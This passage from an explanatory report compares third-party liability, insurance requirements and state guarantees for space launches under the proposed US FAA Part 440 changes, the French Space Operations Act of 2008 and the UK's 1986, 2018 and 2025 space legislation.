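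It also cited the record of no injuries to uninvolved third parties in about 1,000 US launches since 1986. That record is good evidence that such injuries happen on fewer than about 1 launch in 300, but it is too short to show whether the rate is 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million.

The cost of the change to the government depends on the number of launches. Daleo (2026), in *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity*, reports 217 licensed operations in 2025 and an FAA goal of 10,000 a year by 2035. If each of those 10,000 had a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding its insurance, the government could expect a claim about once in 1,000 years. If the chance were 1 in a million, it could expect one about once a century. Both estimates depend on the FAA's probabilities being right, and they exclude launches whose MPL is above the $500 million ceiling.

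The committee wanted to keep the casualty value at $3 million, which put it at odds with GAO and with earlier industry advice. FAA officials had told GAO in 2021 that they had worked with their standing advisory committee and settled on $5 million. The 2024 committee itself cited two higher figures, an average of $5.2 million for a death in a US general aviation accident and the $7.5 million that the federal disaster agency FEMA put on a life in 2020.

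The committee defended the low casualty value on the grounds that it covers injuries as well as deaths, and that the casualty counts were already cautious enough to compensate. The first point is reasonable, because an injury claim may well be smaller than a claim for a death. The second is hard to reconcile with the proposal to relax the threshold, which would remove much of that caution. In the worked example, a $5 million casualty value alone would raise the MPL to $160 million. With the looser threshold as well, the MPL would be $53 million. With the looser threshold and the committee's lower casualty value, it would be $33 million.

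The committee's underlying concern was cost. It said MPLs were often around $100 million, and that expecting $300 million to $400 million of cover across the whole industry would be unreasonable and probably unachievable.

The committee also complained that operators couldn't see how the FAA reached its numbers. The FAA had refused, without giving a reason, to give the committee full access to the reports of ARCTOS, the contractor behind one of the main modelling tools. The committee asked the FAA to publish its method, show each operator what was driving its MPL and pay for an independent review. Operators could then estimate their MPL early on, and might choose a different site or trajectory to reduce it. A trajectory that reduced the MPL by passing over fewer people would also benefit the public.

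Several other proposals would take people or property out of the calculation, or make it easier to meet:

- Guests who knowingly watch from inside a hazardous area would come under the looser 1 in 100,000 threshold, because they have accepted the risk. At present they count as ordinary members of the public. (This part of the committee's report still uses 1 in 10 million for everyone else, which doesn't match its main recommendation.)
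- Operators would no longer have to insure against injuries to government personnel. In 1998 the FAA refused to take responsibility for those injuries, because federal law forbids agencies to take on open-ended debts that Congress hasn't funded. The committee replied that the guarantee above the insurance is just as unfunded, and the FAA accepts that.
- The FAA would list acceptable alternatives to insurance, such as letters of credit and guarantees from a parent company. It would also set a procedure for releasing an operator's money after a mishap. Some operators deposit the entire MPL in an account, and the rules don't explain how they get it back if the rocket fails without hurting anyone.
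- The FAA would treat insurance as available at a "reasonable cost" only if the price left the operator able to compete in the world launch market. This could considerably reduce the amount that operators have to buy.

Of the 29 members, 26 agreed with the report as written and one, Northrop Grumman, agreed with editorial comments. Ascendant Spaceflight Services objected on one point, wanting the MPL definition to exclude government astronauts, customers, employees and contractors involved in a launch. Astra abstained, and nobody voted against. The launch companies had an interest in lower requirements, but the insurers and brokers also voted for the report, even though they would presumably sell less cover.

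### No published proposal by December 2026

The FAA told GAO in September 2025 that it had finished evaluating the committee's recommendations and done its own research on the casualty value. It planned to start a rulemaking on Part 440 in early 2026.

The FAA doesn't seem to have published a proposal by early December 2026, although it may have begun work internally. The rules as they stood on 6 August 2026 still had both thresholds and were last amended in September 2024. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, a list running from May to mid-September 2026, has nothing on Part 440. But the list is incomplete, because it omits a plan to waive some environmental requirements for launch licences, which the agency announced in July in its *LIFTOFF* (2026).

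The FAA has also proposed changes to other space rules. Daleo counts 11, all to Part 450, which covers launch and reentry licences. One would leave launch personnel out of the calculation of the public's exposure to debris. Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026) describes three more, including to how operators show that they have protected against accidents with multiple casualties, and gives 9 December as the deadline for public comment. Ryan's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (2026) reports that a broader overhaul of licensing is due in 2027.

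These changes could still affect insurance indirectly, because the FAA bases the MPL on the same flight safety analysis it uses for licensing. For now, the casualty value remains at $3 million and the third-party threshold at 1 in 10 million.

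## How does French law recover money from operators and guarantee the rest?

Under French law, every claim for damage to third parties goes to one company, the operator. For a launch, the operator usually pays up to €60 million and the state pays the rest, with no upper limit. These rules come from the Space Operations Act of 3 June 2008, which turned older arrangements between the French government and Arianespace into a law for all operators.

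### Why France legislated in 2008

France is a launching state for every rocket that takes off from Kourou in French Guiana, whoever owns it. The Guiana Space Centre there has had launch facilities since 1967, and since 1976 France has made it available to the European Space Agency (ESA), an organisation of European governments. By 2007 the centre was preparing to host Russia's Soyuz and Europe's smaller Vega rocket as well as Ariane.

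France had also agreed to carry most of the cost of accidents there. The European Commission's *Aide d'Etat N 208/2007* (2007), a decision on whether EU competition rules allowed the French scheme, describes the earlier agreements. Under one from May 1976, ESA would pay for damage from development flights and France for damage from Arianespace's commercial flights. In a declaration that took effect in 1980, eight European governments confirmed that France would pay the victims of any Ariane launch Arianespace conducted.

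Arianespace in turn promised to repay the French government up to a limit. *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (Lasbordes, 2008), the National Assembly's report on the bill, gives the limit as 400 million francs per launch in 2001 and €60 million in 2007. At the official conversion rate, 400 million francs was €61 million, so the change was mostly rounding. France thus had a recourse claim and a state guarantee before it had a space law, but only for one company.

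Satellite operators such as Eutelsat had become private companies by then, and no French law required them to seek permission for what they did in orbit. A victim could also sue anyone involved in a launch, including the satellite maker and its subcontractors.

In July 2004 the prime minister, Jean-Pierre Raffarin, asked for a study from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises the government on legislation. The Conseil adopted its report, *Pour une politique juridique des activités spatiales* (2006), in April 2006. According to Lasbordes, the Conseil thought it paradoxical for a leading space power to host launches without a suitable legal framework. The report ended with a draft bill, most of which the government kept.

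A report to the Sénat, the upper house, shows that the law had a commercial motive as well as the aims of safety and protecting public money. The Conseil d'État wanted it to give France "legal competitiveness", meaning that the terms of liability would attract business to Kourou. Congress had made much the same argument for the American guarantee twenty years earlier. The bill passed with little disagreement, and one opposition speaker mainly regretted that it had taken so long.

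### Who needs an authorisation

Article 2 of *LOI n° 2008-518 du 3 juin 2008 relative aux opérations spatiales* (Légifrance, 2008, text as of May 2024) requires any operator, French or foreign, to get an authorisation before launching from French territory or bringing an object back there. French operators also need one for launches and returns elsewhere, and for controlling a satellite in orbit. A French person or company that buys a launch needs one too. These cases closely follow the ways a country becomes a launching state, so nearly every activity France might have to pay for needs its approval.

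Under Article 3, an operator also needs permission to hand over control of an authorised satellite, and a French operator needs permission to take over a satellite that France never authorised. France remains a launching state after a sale, but it can at least refuse a buyer it doesn't trust.

Under Article 4 the government examines the applicant's record, finances and competence, and CNES, the French space agency, checks that the applicant's systems meet the technical rules. The government can attach conditions to the authorisation, for example to limit space debris. Article 8 lets officials give instructions at any time, possibly including an order to destroy the rocket in flight, but they must consult the operator first unless there is immediate danger. Decree 2009-643 of 9 June 2009 sets out how to apply. In 2007 CNES still held shares in Arianespace, so it was not a wholly neutral inspector,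 but the Commission was satisfied with the steps France was taking to prevent conflicts of interest.

A company that launches without an authorisation faces a fine of €200,000, which is small next to the price of a launch. More seriously, it loses both the cap on what it owes the state and the state's guarantee.

### Insurance or another financial guarantee

Article 6 requires the operator to hold insurance up to the amount set in its authorisation for as long as it can be liable. With government approval, it can use another financial guarantee instead, so a company can avoid buying a policy by showing that it has enough money to pay. Lasbordes notes that French nuclear law gave operators the same choice.

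As in the United States, the cover must protect everyone a victim might pursue, including the French state and its public bodies, ESA and its member states, and the companies that built the rocket or satellite or took part in the flight. If a foreign government claims compensation from France, the insurer can therefore pay France directly.

The Act also allows exemptions. Satellite operators already bought liability insurance for launch, manoeuvres and bringing a satellite down, and carried the risk themselves in between. Lasbordes wanted the decree to preserve that practice. He also wanted policies to cover any damage whose cause arose while the policy was in force, because years can pass between a fault in orbit and the damage it does. Answering a deputy's question (Warsmann, *Question écrite n° 37951*), the ministry said it had put the insurance rules into the general decree on authorisations.

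### One company answers for the damage

Article 13, as translated by CNES lawyers Clerc and Mariez, makes the operator "solely liable" for damage that its space operations cause to third parties. Directing all claims to one party in this way is called channelling. If a faulty valve brings an Ariane down on a fishing village, the villagers sue the launch company and don't have to find out who made the valve. The valve maker can't be liable to them under French law, even if it was careless.

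The idea of directing victims' claims to the operator comes from nuclear power. Under the Paris Convention of 1960, victims of a nuclear accident claim against the plant's operator and not its suppliers. Lasbordes gives two reasons for copying this rule: the risk is exceptional, and victims would struggle to identify the responsible firm among the many that take part in a launch. American law leaves victims free to sue any of those firms.

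The operator is strictly liable for damage on the ground and in the air, and liable elsewhere only if at fault. The Liability Convention holds states to the same standards, so French law avoids a gap in the American scheme, where the United States can owe a foreign state for an accident that leaves the operator owing nothing. But the operator can reduce its liability by proving any fault of the victim, whereas France could reduce its own under the Convention only by proving gross negligence or intent.

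Under the Act, "damage" means harm to people, property, public health or the environment that a space object directly causes, but not the consequences of using a satellite's signal. The owner of a ship that runs aground because a navigation satellite failed therefore has no claim.

Channelling works only where courts apply French law, so a Brazilian court could still order the satellite's manufacturer to pay. The Commission saw this problem, which is why the state guarantee also protects the other participants during the launch phase, which runs from when the launch becomes irreversible until the payload separates.

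### When the operator's liability ends

Under Article 13 the operator's liability ends once it has met all the obligations in its authorisation, or at the latest one year after it should have met them. After that, the state is liable instead. Suppose a company's final obligation is to move a satellite to a disposal orbit and shut it down by 2030, and it does so on time. If the satellite falls on a warehouse in 2050, the state owes the compensation. An American operator would still be legally liable in the same situation.

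The one-year limit also protects operators that don't do what they promised. Read literally, it ends a company's liability a year after the deadline, whether its satellite broke down before it could reach its disposal orbit or the company was careless about getting it there. Liability continues only if the fault was intentional. Otherwise, the state would have to rely on its other powers, such as withdrawing the authorisation or fining a company that ignores a formal order. Lasbordes, who proposed the time limit, presented it as extending a rule that already applied to launches.

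### The state's recourse claim

Article 14 gives the state a recourse claim, which the treaties leave to national law. If France has compensated a foreign state under the Outer Space Treaty or the Liability Convention, it can recover the money from the operator that caused the damage, minus anything the operator's insurer has already paid the French state. The government told the Sénat that the purpose was to limit the burden on public finances.

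For an authorised operation, the state can recover no more than the amount fixed in the authorisation, which sets one cap for damage during the launch phase and another for damage afterwards. The cap does not apply if the operator caused the damage intentionally. French courts sometimes treat gross negligence as equivalent to intent, but Lasbordes insists on a strict reading here, under which a reckless operator keeps its cap.

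France can pursue an unauthorised operator for the full amount, because its liability has no cap. This applies to foreign companies too, though Lasbordes expected France to find it hard to collect from them.

The state has no recourse claim if the damage came from an act aimed at the state's own interests, such as a terrorist attack on a launch. The National Assembly took this exception from nuclear law. It seems fair, since the attackers would be targeting France and not the company, but Article 13 has no equivalent for victims' lawsuits, so victims of the same attack could still make the operator pay its share.

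### The state guarantee

If the victims go to court instead, Article 15 has the state pay whatever part of the award exceeds the amount in the authorisation. There are several conditions:

- The operator had an authorisation for the operation.
- A court has ordered the operator to compensate a third party. The article doesn't mention settlements, which the American guarantee covers.
- The operator conducted the operation from France or another country in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), or from facilities under their jurisdiction.
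- The operator did not cause the damage intentionally.
- The operator told the government about the lawsuit. Article 18 lets the state take over the defence, and a company that keeps quiet loses the guarantee.

A French firm that launched from northern Norway would qualify, but one that launched from Scotland would not, now that the United Kingdom has left the EU.

The guarantee also covers French nationals, who can't use the Liability Convention against their own state. It therefore matters more than the treaties to people who live around Kourou.

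Only a finance law can commit the French state to a guarantee, so Parliament had to authorise this one separately, in the amending finance law of December 2008. The budget minister's bill for that law, *Projet de loi de finances rectificative pour 2008* (Woerth, 2008), would also have withdrawn the guarantee from operators that seriously breached the conditions of their authorisation. The Assembly's finance committee objected in *Amendement n° 56* (Carrez, 2008) that Parliament had already settled the guarantee's conditions in June and that "serious breach" was too vague. The Space Operations Act itself names only intentional fault as an exception.

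Withdrawing the guarantee after a serious breach would give operators a strong reason to comply, but it would harm victims if the operator couldn't pay the full award. The committee's amendment didn't address this trade-off.

The French Parliament approved the guarantee in advance, whereas Congress would vote only after an accident. Under France's 2001 organic law on budgets, payments on state guarantees can exceed the sum that Parliament has set aside for them, so an injured party doesn't have to wait for a new vote.

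### The amount: €50 million to €70 million

Articles 16 and 17 leave the amount to each authorisation, within the finance law's limits of €50 million and €70 million. For launches, the usual figure is €60 million, the same as in Arianespace's old agreement.

The government is supposed to consider the risk of the operation and, for launches, the characteristics of the site, but it has little room to do so. The most dangerous operation can cost its operator only €20 million more than the safest, whereas the FAA's requirements have varied more than tenfold between launches. The French method is much simpler, and operators know roughly what they will have to insure before they apply, something American operators asked the FAA for in 2024, but an operator saves little by choosing a safer trajectory.

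Lasbordes even suggested setting a lower amount for the launch than for the years in orbit. Launches are riskier, and the operator is strictly liable for most of the damage they could cause, so each million euros of cover costs more. A lower amount would bring the premiums for the two phases closer together. This makes sense as a way to keep insurance affordable, but the state would take over at a lower level of damage in the phase where an accident is more likely.

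The Commission noted in 2007 that France could revise the amounts as the insurance market grew. However, €60 million buys about a third less than 400 million francs did in 2001, so inflation has moved some of the risk to the state.

### Two routes to the same bill

France can recover money from an operator only up to a set amount, and its guarantee covers damage above that amount. Suppose an authorised rocket from Kourou does €200 million of damage in Suriname, and the authorisation sets the amount at €60 million. If Suriname claims under the Convention, France pays €200 million and recovers €60 million from the operator or its insurer. If the victims sue the operator and win, the insurer pays the first €60 million and France pays the other €140 million.

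Lasbordes calls this financial neutrality. Victims can choose between diplomacy and the courts without changing who ends up paying, so neither the operator nor the state has a reason to steer them towards one route.

The neutrality does not hold in every case, because Article 15 sets stricter conditions for the guarantee than Article 14 sets for the cap on recourse. The guarantee applies only to operations conducted from the European Economic Area, a condition the cap doesn't have. After the launch phase, the guarantee covers only damage on the ground or in the air, while the cap covers damage anywhere. The table shows what the operator and its insurer would pay for €200 million of damage.

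| Accident | If a foreign state claims from France | If the victims sue the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised rocket from Kourou hits a town | €60 million | €60 million |
| French firm's authorised rocket from outside the European Economic Area hits a town | €60 million | €200 million |
| French operator's satellite carelessly hits another in orbit, years after launch | €60 million | €200 million |
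| Satellite falls on a town after the operator's liability has ended | nothing | nothing |
| Rocket without an authorisation hits a town | €200 million | €200 million |
| Operator causes the damage intentionally | €200 million | €200 million |

A collision in orbit is probably the most important exception, since many French operators run satellites and few launch rockets. The owner of the other satellite would do better to sue the French company if it is rich, and otherwise to ask their own government to claim from France. In the last two rows, the operator may well be unable to pay. France still owes a foreign state the whole sum, but victims who can only go to court could recover no more than the company has.

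### Waivers by law

American operators have to sign cross-waivers with their customers and contractors, and in France the Act itself has the same effect. Under Article 19, once insurance or the state guarantee has paid a third party, the participants can't recover the money from each other. They can't contract out of this rule, and the only exception is intentional fault.

Article 20 covers the participants' own losses. If a rocket destroys the satellite it is carrying, the satellite's owner can't claim against the launch company or anyone else it has a contract with. The parties can agree otherwise, but only for damage that occurs while a satellite is being built or controlled in orbit.

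The industry's contracts already contained waivers of this kind, but Lasbordes explains that they were legally weak. A French court could strike out a waiver in a sale if the goods had a hidden defect and the buyer worked in a different trade from the seller.

### Was the guarantee illegal state aid?

EU law restricts state aid, the help that governments give to selected companies, because it can distort competition between member states. France notified the European Commission of the bill in April 2007, and the Commission approved the guarantee on 23 October after several requests for more information.

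The Commission found that the guarantee was state aid because it used public money, favoured one industry and saved operators the cost of insuring larger losses. The guarantee also disadvantaged companies that launched from outside the European Economic Area. The Commission's list of European launch companies included two German ones, Eurockot and Cosmos International, that flew Russian rockets from Russia.

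No existing exemption applied, so the Commission weighed the benefits against the harm to competition. It accepted that a safe and growing space industry was in Europe's interest. It thought launches resembled nuclear power more than aviation, since accidents were rare but could be very serious. It also shared the worry about flag states, because victims would always turn to the most solvent launching state, even if that state had little control over the company.

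The Commission's reasons for needing a guarantee are less convincing. It described the risk of third-party damage as unquantifiable, although the FAA was already estimating a maximum probable loss for each American launch. It also noted that the insurance market was small, with a total capacity of about $500 million per event for all kinds of space risk, roughly the cost of one launch with its satellites. That is a good argument for some cap, but not for one as low as €60 million, when NASA had required far more cover from its shuttle customers.

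On proportionality, the Commission noted that operators still paid the first part of any loss, which it thought gave them an extra incentive to control their risks. That reasoning holds for losses up to €60 million. On competition, it noted that operators from other member states, including SES of Luxembourg and Hispasat of Spain, could use the guarantee on equal terms, and that Arianespace had 22 shareholders from several countries.

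The guarantee has no expiry date, because damage from a space object can happen decades after launch. France instead promised to resubmit the scheme to the Commission within ten years of the law taking effect, which meant by 2018, and the Commission treated this as a time limit on the aid. This limit is much weaker than the American expiry date, because the French guarantee continues under the Act even if nobody renews it.

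### Changes since 2008

Parliament and the government have amended the Act several times, but the core of the liability rules in Articles 13 to 20 had the same wording in May 2024 as in 2008. The main addition is Article 13-1, from a government ordinance of February 2022. It allows the state and an operator working for it on national defence to agree that the operator will not be solely liable. The ordinance also took the state's own defence operations out of the authorisation system.

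A military programming law of August 2023 extended the launch phase to include recovering the reusable parts of a rocket. If a returning booster misses its landing site and hits a house, the launch-phase amount therefore applies, and the guarantee protects the suppliers as well as the operator. The law also brought constellations under the Act, treating each as a single group of satellites. A constellation's control phase, which follows the launch phase, lasts until the last working satellite has finished, so an operator that keeps adding satellites could remain in that phase for decades.

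The most recent military programming law, *LOI no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), lets projects at the Guiana Space Centre that serve defence or space policy qualify as being of major national interest, which speeds up planning. More launch capacity there would mean more flights for which France is a launching state. On each flight, the operator would still cover the first €50 million to €70 million of damage before the state paid.

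## How did the United Kingdom move from an unlimited indemnity to a compulsory cap?

For almost thirty years, British law made operators repay the government for every claim their space activities caused, however large. The government capped this liability for most satellite missions in 2015. Parliament's 2018 law on launches from British soil left the cap to the regulator's discretion, and the cap became compulsory only in February 2026.

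### The 1986 Act and the €60 million cap

Section 10 of the Outer Space Act 1986 required anyone carrying on a space activity under the Act to indemnify the government against claims for damage or loss arising from that activity. The Act did not cap the indemnity or offer a state guarantee. If a British company's satellite had fallen on a Brazilian town and Brazil had claimed £1 billion from the United Kingdom, the company would have owed the government £1 billion.

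Most satellite firms could not have paid that much, but their lenders and shareholders still had to allow for an accident that would bankrupt the firm.

Lord Hendy, a transport minister, later told the House of Lords that firms couldn't buy unlimited insurance either, according to a transcript on the website Westminster Brief. Their French competitors had had a cap in law since 2008.

The Deregulation Act 2015 amended the 1986 Act to limit the indemnity, and from October 2015 the limit was €60 million for standard missions. France uses the same figure for most launches. The regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), now explains the policy to applicants in its *Guidance on insurance requirements and liabilities under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2025). A standard mission is a single satellite on an established launcher, with a proven design and recognised operating practices. The limit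 can be higher if the mission is new in kind or scale, uses unproven technology, or poses poorly understood risks, so operators of riskier missions have less certainty about their limit.

The operator usually has to insure the whole €60 million. The CAA can waive the insurance for a low-risk satellite that starts its flight at or below the height of the International Space Station. But the operator remains liable, as a government table, *Third-party liability insurance requirements and limits of operator liability* (2022), shows. A university spin-out with an uninsured, shoebox-sized satellite could still owe the government €60 million.

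The 2015 change limited only what the government could reclaim from the operator. Victims who sued the operator in an ordinary court could still win any amount, and the operator had no state guarantee to help pay it.

### A law for launches from British soil

The 1986 Act now mainly covers what British companies and nationals do abroad, such as buying a launch in Florida, as Chambers and Partners' *Space Law 2025* (2025) explains. The *Space Industry Act 2018* covers spaceflight from the United Kingdom, including launching a rocket, landing one and controlling a satellite from a British site. Most of its liability rules took effect on 29 July 2021.

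Under section 34, victims can recover from the operator without proving negligence if a spacecraft, or anything that falls from one, causes injury or damage in the United Kingdom or its territorial sea, or to aircraft flying overhead. The 1986 Act gave them no such right. A crofter in Shetland whose barn is burned down by a rocket, for example, doesn't have to find out which part of the rocket failed. The CAA's reason for the rule is that people in Britain should have the same protection as the Liability Convention gives foreigners.

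Some people, including crew, passengers and staff at the launch site, can't use this right, but they can still sue under ordinary law if they can prove fault. A victim whose own negligence contributed to the injury also loses this right. The Convention and French law treat careless victims more leniently.

The section also protects operators by barring trespass and nuisance claims over spaceflight that substantially complies with the Act, so a neighbouring crofter has no claim over the noise.

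The crofter could also sue the spaceport or the maker of a faulty valve by proving fault, because British law, unlike French law, doesn't channel claims to the operator. If the operator has to pay only because of strict liability, section 34 lets it recover the money from whoever was to blame. But the CAA can require cross-waivers as a licence condition, and these may remove that right.

Section 36 keeps the operator's indemnity from the 1986 Act. Anyone who carries out spaceflight activities must indemnify the government, the regulator and several other public bodies against any claims arising from those activities, except claims for damage that results from following the regulator's instructions. Unlike the French recourse claim, the British indemnity also covers claims that people bring against their own government.

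The indemnity can also last much longer. A UK operator that leaves a dead satellite in orbit must keep indemnifying the government after its duty to hold insurance has ended, whereas in France the state would normally take over the liability within a year.

### When the state may pay and when it must

The 2018 Act deals separately with an operator's liability to victims and its liability to the government. Section 34 allows regulations to cap liability to victims, and regulation 220 of the Space Industry Regulations 2021 made that cap compulsory in every operator licence. For liability to the government, section 12(2) provided only that a licence "may" specify a limit.

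Section 35 then divides the state's own role into a duty and a power:

- If a victim's claim is above the cap, the Secretary of State "must" pay the victim the difference.
- If the operator's liability is within the cap but above its insurance, the Secretary of State "may" pay the difference on the operator's behalf.

Suppose a licence caps liability at £30 million but requires only £20 million of insurance, because insurers won't sell more. A rocket then does £50 million of damage in Scotland. The insurer pays the first £20 million, and the state must pay the £20 million above the cap. The operator must pay the remaining £10 million unless the minister chooses to help.

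Operators can't increase the state's share by buying too little insurance. The Act measures the gap between insurance and cap using the insurance they have or the insurance their licence requires, whichever is greater. In most cases the CAA sets the required insurance and the cap at the same amount, so there is no gap. If it has to set the cap higher, it first checks that the operator could afford the difference.

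The duty to pay victims was added late. In January 2018 the House of Commons Library's *The Space Industry Bill 2017-2019*, a briefing for MPs, noted that ministers had promised to make this payment compulsory. It said MPs were likely to debate whether the cap should be compulsory too, but the Act passed that March kept the word "may" in section 12(2), leaving the cap optional. Lord Willetts, who remembered the original debates and later chaired the UK Space Agency, suspected that "bean-counters in the Treasury" had hoped to avoid a speculative long-term liability.

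The guarantee above the cap has no ceiling. The government could set one by regulation, but the CAA reports no plan to do so. The American guarantee depends on a vote after the accident, but nothing in section 35 makes the UK government's duty to pay depend on one. Section 38 also allows the government, with the Treasury's consent, to provide insurance or reinsurance itself, which could matter if insurers stopped covering launches.

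Under the optional cap, a licence could limit victims' claims against an operator without limiting the operator's indemnity to the government. If a licence had capped victims' claims at £20 million but left the indemnity unlimited, a foreign state could have claimed £50 million from the United Kingdom, and the government could have demanded all of it from the operator. If an accident had caused the same damage in Scotland, the government would have paid victims the £30 million above the cap under section 35. It might then have tried to recover that money from the operator as a claim "brought against the government". A court might well have rejected this second demand, but an investor reading the Act couldn't be sure.

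### The modelled insurance requirement

For launches, the amount comes from the modelled insurance requirement (MIR), the CAA's calculation of how much insurance a UK launch needs. The MIR resembles the American maximum probable loss (MPL). To calculate it, the CAA considers a range of accidents that could reasonably happen on that mission and prices the damage using a fixed set of values.

| Type of damage | Value |
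|---|---|
| Death | £221,000 per person |
| Injury | £199,000 per person |
| Homes and business premises, including business interruption | £1,843 per square metre |
| Farmland | £1.95 per square metre |
| Environmental damage | £250,000 for every launch |

Suppose a rocket stage hits a factory with 5,000 square metres of floor space, killing 10 people and injuring 20. The deaths would count for £2.2 million, the injuries for £4.0 million and the building for £9.2 million. The flat sum for the environment would bring the total to about £15.7 million. The US regulator would count $90 million for the 30 casualties alone.

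The British values are so much lower because the Government Actuary's Department helped set them from average UK compensation awards. The values are probably a fair guide to what a British court would award in an ordinary case. An injury costs nearly as much as a death, presumably because a badly injured person may need care for decades, while damages for a death mostly replace the family's lost support.

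Low values reduce the amount of insurance needed. In the factory example, casualties make up about 40% of the total, roughly half their usual share in the United States. A British operator therefore saves relatively little on insurance by choosing a route that puts fewer people at risk, unless the route also puts fewer buildings at risk.

The CAA accepts that a court award or settlement could exceed its modelled estimate. The operator's liability would stay at the cap, and the state would pay the rest. This may matter most for accidents abroad, where awards could be higher than the British average.

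The flat £250,000 for environmental damage also looks low. Canada claimed many times more for cleaning up after the nuclear-powered satellite Cosmos 954, although few rockets carry a nuclear power source.

The model includes lost business only if it results from physical damage, so income a fishing crew loses by staying out of an area during a launch does not increase the required insurance. The insurance must run for at least 30 days after launch, and policies on the market last up to a year.

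British operators can challenge the figure more easily than American ones. An applicant can run its own model, using the same values, and ask the CAA to adopt the result. If the CAA refuses, the applicant can appeal on the grounds that the CAA made an error of law or fact, or misused its discretion.

The government intended the values to last for five years from July 2021, with a formal review at the end. It also promised to look at them again after the first launches and every year after that.

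### Is the cap on a British launch €60 million?

The cap for a rocket launched from the United Kingdom normally equals its modelled insurance requirement, which changes from launch to launch. Some accounts give this cap as €60 million, but that figure applies to most satellite missions and to buying a launch abroad.

| Activity | Act | Cap on what the operator owes |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a rocket from the UK | 2018 | The modelled insurance requirement, in most cases |
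| Buying a launch from the UK | 2018 | The same as the launch operator's |
| Controlling a satellite from the UK | 2018 | €60 million for a standard mission, possibly more for others |
| Buying a launch abroad | 1986 | €60 million |
| Controlling a satellite from abroad | 1986 | €60 million for a standard mission, possibly more for others |

The confusion probably began with the government's own documents. *Guidance for stakeholders on insurance and liabilities requirements*, written while the regulations were still in draft, applied the €60 million to buying a launch as well as to work in orbit. The government's 2022 table treated launches from the UK and launches abroad separately. The CAA's 2025 guidance follows the table in its main explanation, but one later paragraph still repeats the old rule for customers.

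The owner of a satellite launched from Shetland therefore has two caps in turn. During the launch, its cap is the same as the rocket company's, and once the satellite separates, its cap is normally €60 million (roughly £50 million). The launch cap may well be smaller. It would be £15.7 million if the modelled loss were the factory accident.

### When the cap does not apply

An operator loses its cap if it is liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or if it caused the damage by breaking the Act, the regulations or a condition of its licence. Under regulations 219 to 221, it then owes the full amount to both the government and victims, and the state no longer has to pay victims above the cap.

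This exception is much wider than the French one, which covers only intentional fault. In Britain even a minor breach can be enough if it caused the damage.

The rule gives operators a strong reason to follow their licences, but victims could be worse off when an operator breaches one. Suppose a company skips a check that its licence requires, and its rocket does £60 million of damage in a Scottish town. The company has £20 million of insurance and £5 million of its own. If it had done the check, the state would have paid the £40 million above the insurance. Instead, the company owes all £60 million, and the victims may get only £25 million. The government could decide to help them, but section 35 wouldn't oblige it to.

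If the same rocket had come down in Norway, the Norwegian government could claim the whole £60 million from the United Kingdom under the Convention, whether or not the operator had complied with its licence. Section 34 was meant to give people in Britain the same protection as foreigners, but in this case it doesn't.

### From "may" to "must"

Space companies objected to the word "may" well before Parliament changed it. John Grady, the Labour MP who introduced the 2025 Bill, described the history in the Commons debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill* (2025). Many respondents to a 2020 government consultation wanted a firmer legal guarantee of a cap. The government agreed but needed an Act of Parliament to provide one, so in the meantime it promised to include a limit in every operator licence. A government taskforce recommended a compulsory cap in 2021,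 and companies asked for one again in a UK Space Agency consultation in 2021–22.

Ministers couldn't make the cap compulsory by regulation, because section 12(2) gave them no power to. Jonathan Lord, then a Conservative MP, introduced a Bill that passed the Commons in early 2024, but it ran out of time in the Lords when Rishi Sunak called a general election. The Bill would have replaced "may" with "must" in section 12 and "any" with "the" in section 36. Grady's Bill made the same two substitutions.

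Grady's main argument was that a policy is much easier to withdraw than a statute. A later government could have stopped capping the indemnity, and investors who had already paid for rockets and launch sites would have had little chance of challenging the decision in court. He accepted that a statute isn't absolute protection, since Parliament can repeal it. He also argued that other launching countries limit liability or offer a state guarantee, so companies could go elsewhere.

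This is a reasonable account of how investors think, but it doesn't show how much difference the word made. Grady said that the uncertainty was deterring investment but gave no example of a project it had stopped. If the regulator followed the government's policy, no operator licensed under the 2018 Act ever had an unlimited indemnity. Some supporters described what the Act allowed as if it were what the government was doing. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that operators "face uncapped or unlimited liability".

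The Department for Transport's *Space Industry (Indemnities) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) put the extra cost to the government at zero because the Bill matched existing policy. That is right if the policy would have stayed the same. But the Bill was valuable to investors only because the policy might have changed, which would have left the state with less risk than it carries now. The cost to the government is the loss of the option to make that change. It may be small, since every government since 2020 had supported the cap.

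Baroness Anelay, a Conservative, opened the Lords debate on 5 September 2025, and peers from all the main parties welcomed the Bill (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2025). Lord Moylan, the Conservative transport spokesman, also supported it, but he was the only speaker to press the case for the taxpayer. He asked what justified moving the risk to the public. He compared the scheme to his car insurance, where he pays the first part of any claim and the insurer pays the rest, but only in return for "quite a chunky premium". He asked whether operators would pay the government anything for its unlimited cover.

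He also worried that operators might buy as little private insurance as possible if the state's cover was free, and that companies might take less care if someone else bore the largest losses, a problem economists call moral hazard. The CAA could inspect a rocket, he said, but not "what is going on inside boardroom heads".

The CAA decides how much insurance an operator must hold, which is a good answer to the first worry. On the second, Hendy replied that the cap would not apply to operators that behaved in a negligent or non-compliant way. This overstated the exception, because an operator loses its cap for gross negligence but keeps it for ordinary carelessness that breaks no rule. For losses above the cap, only the licence conditions and the CAA's inspections push a careless but compliant company to take more care.

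Hendy didn't answer the question about a fee when it was raised in the chamber. Anelay told the House at the Bill's last stage that he had replied to Moylan's detailed questions in a letter. The CAA's guidance mentions no charge for the guarantee. According to Westminster Brief's transcript of the same stage, Moylan told peers that private investors had built the railways without any such transfer of risk, but he accepted that space apparently needed one.

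He also asked about operators without a licence. The Act allows the government to exempt launches from licensing if it has an agreement with another country, for example if the United States launched satellites from Britain through a private contractor. An exempt operator would still have to indemnify the government, but it would have no licence in which to set a cap. Hendy said that no such arrangements existed and that he expected any future agreement to settle who would pay.

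The *Space Industry (Indemnities) Act 2025* (UK Parliament, 2025) received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025 and came into force on 18 February 2026. Sarah Madden, a space lawyer quoted in European Spaceflight's *The UK Amends Launch Liability Rules as RFA Prepares for Inaugural Flight*, said the Act removed the risk of unlimited liability for operators launching from the United Kingdom. This is true for operators that comply with their licences, but the Act left the exceptions in place, so a company that causes an accident by breaking a licence condition still has no cap.

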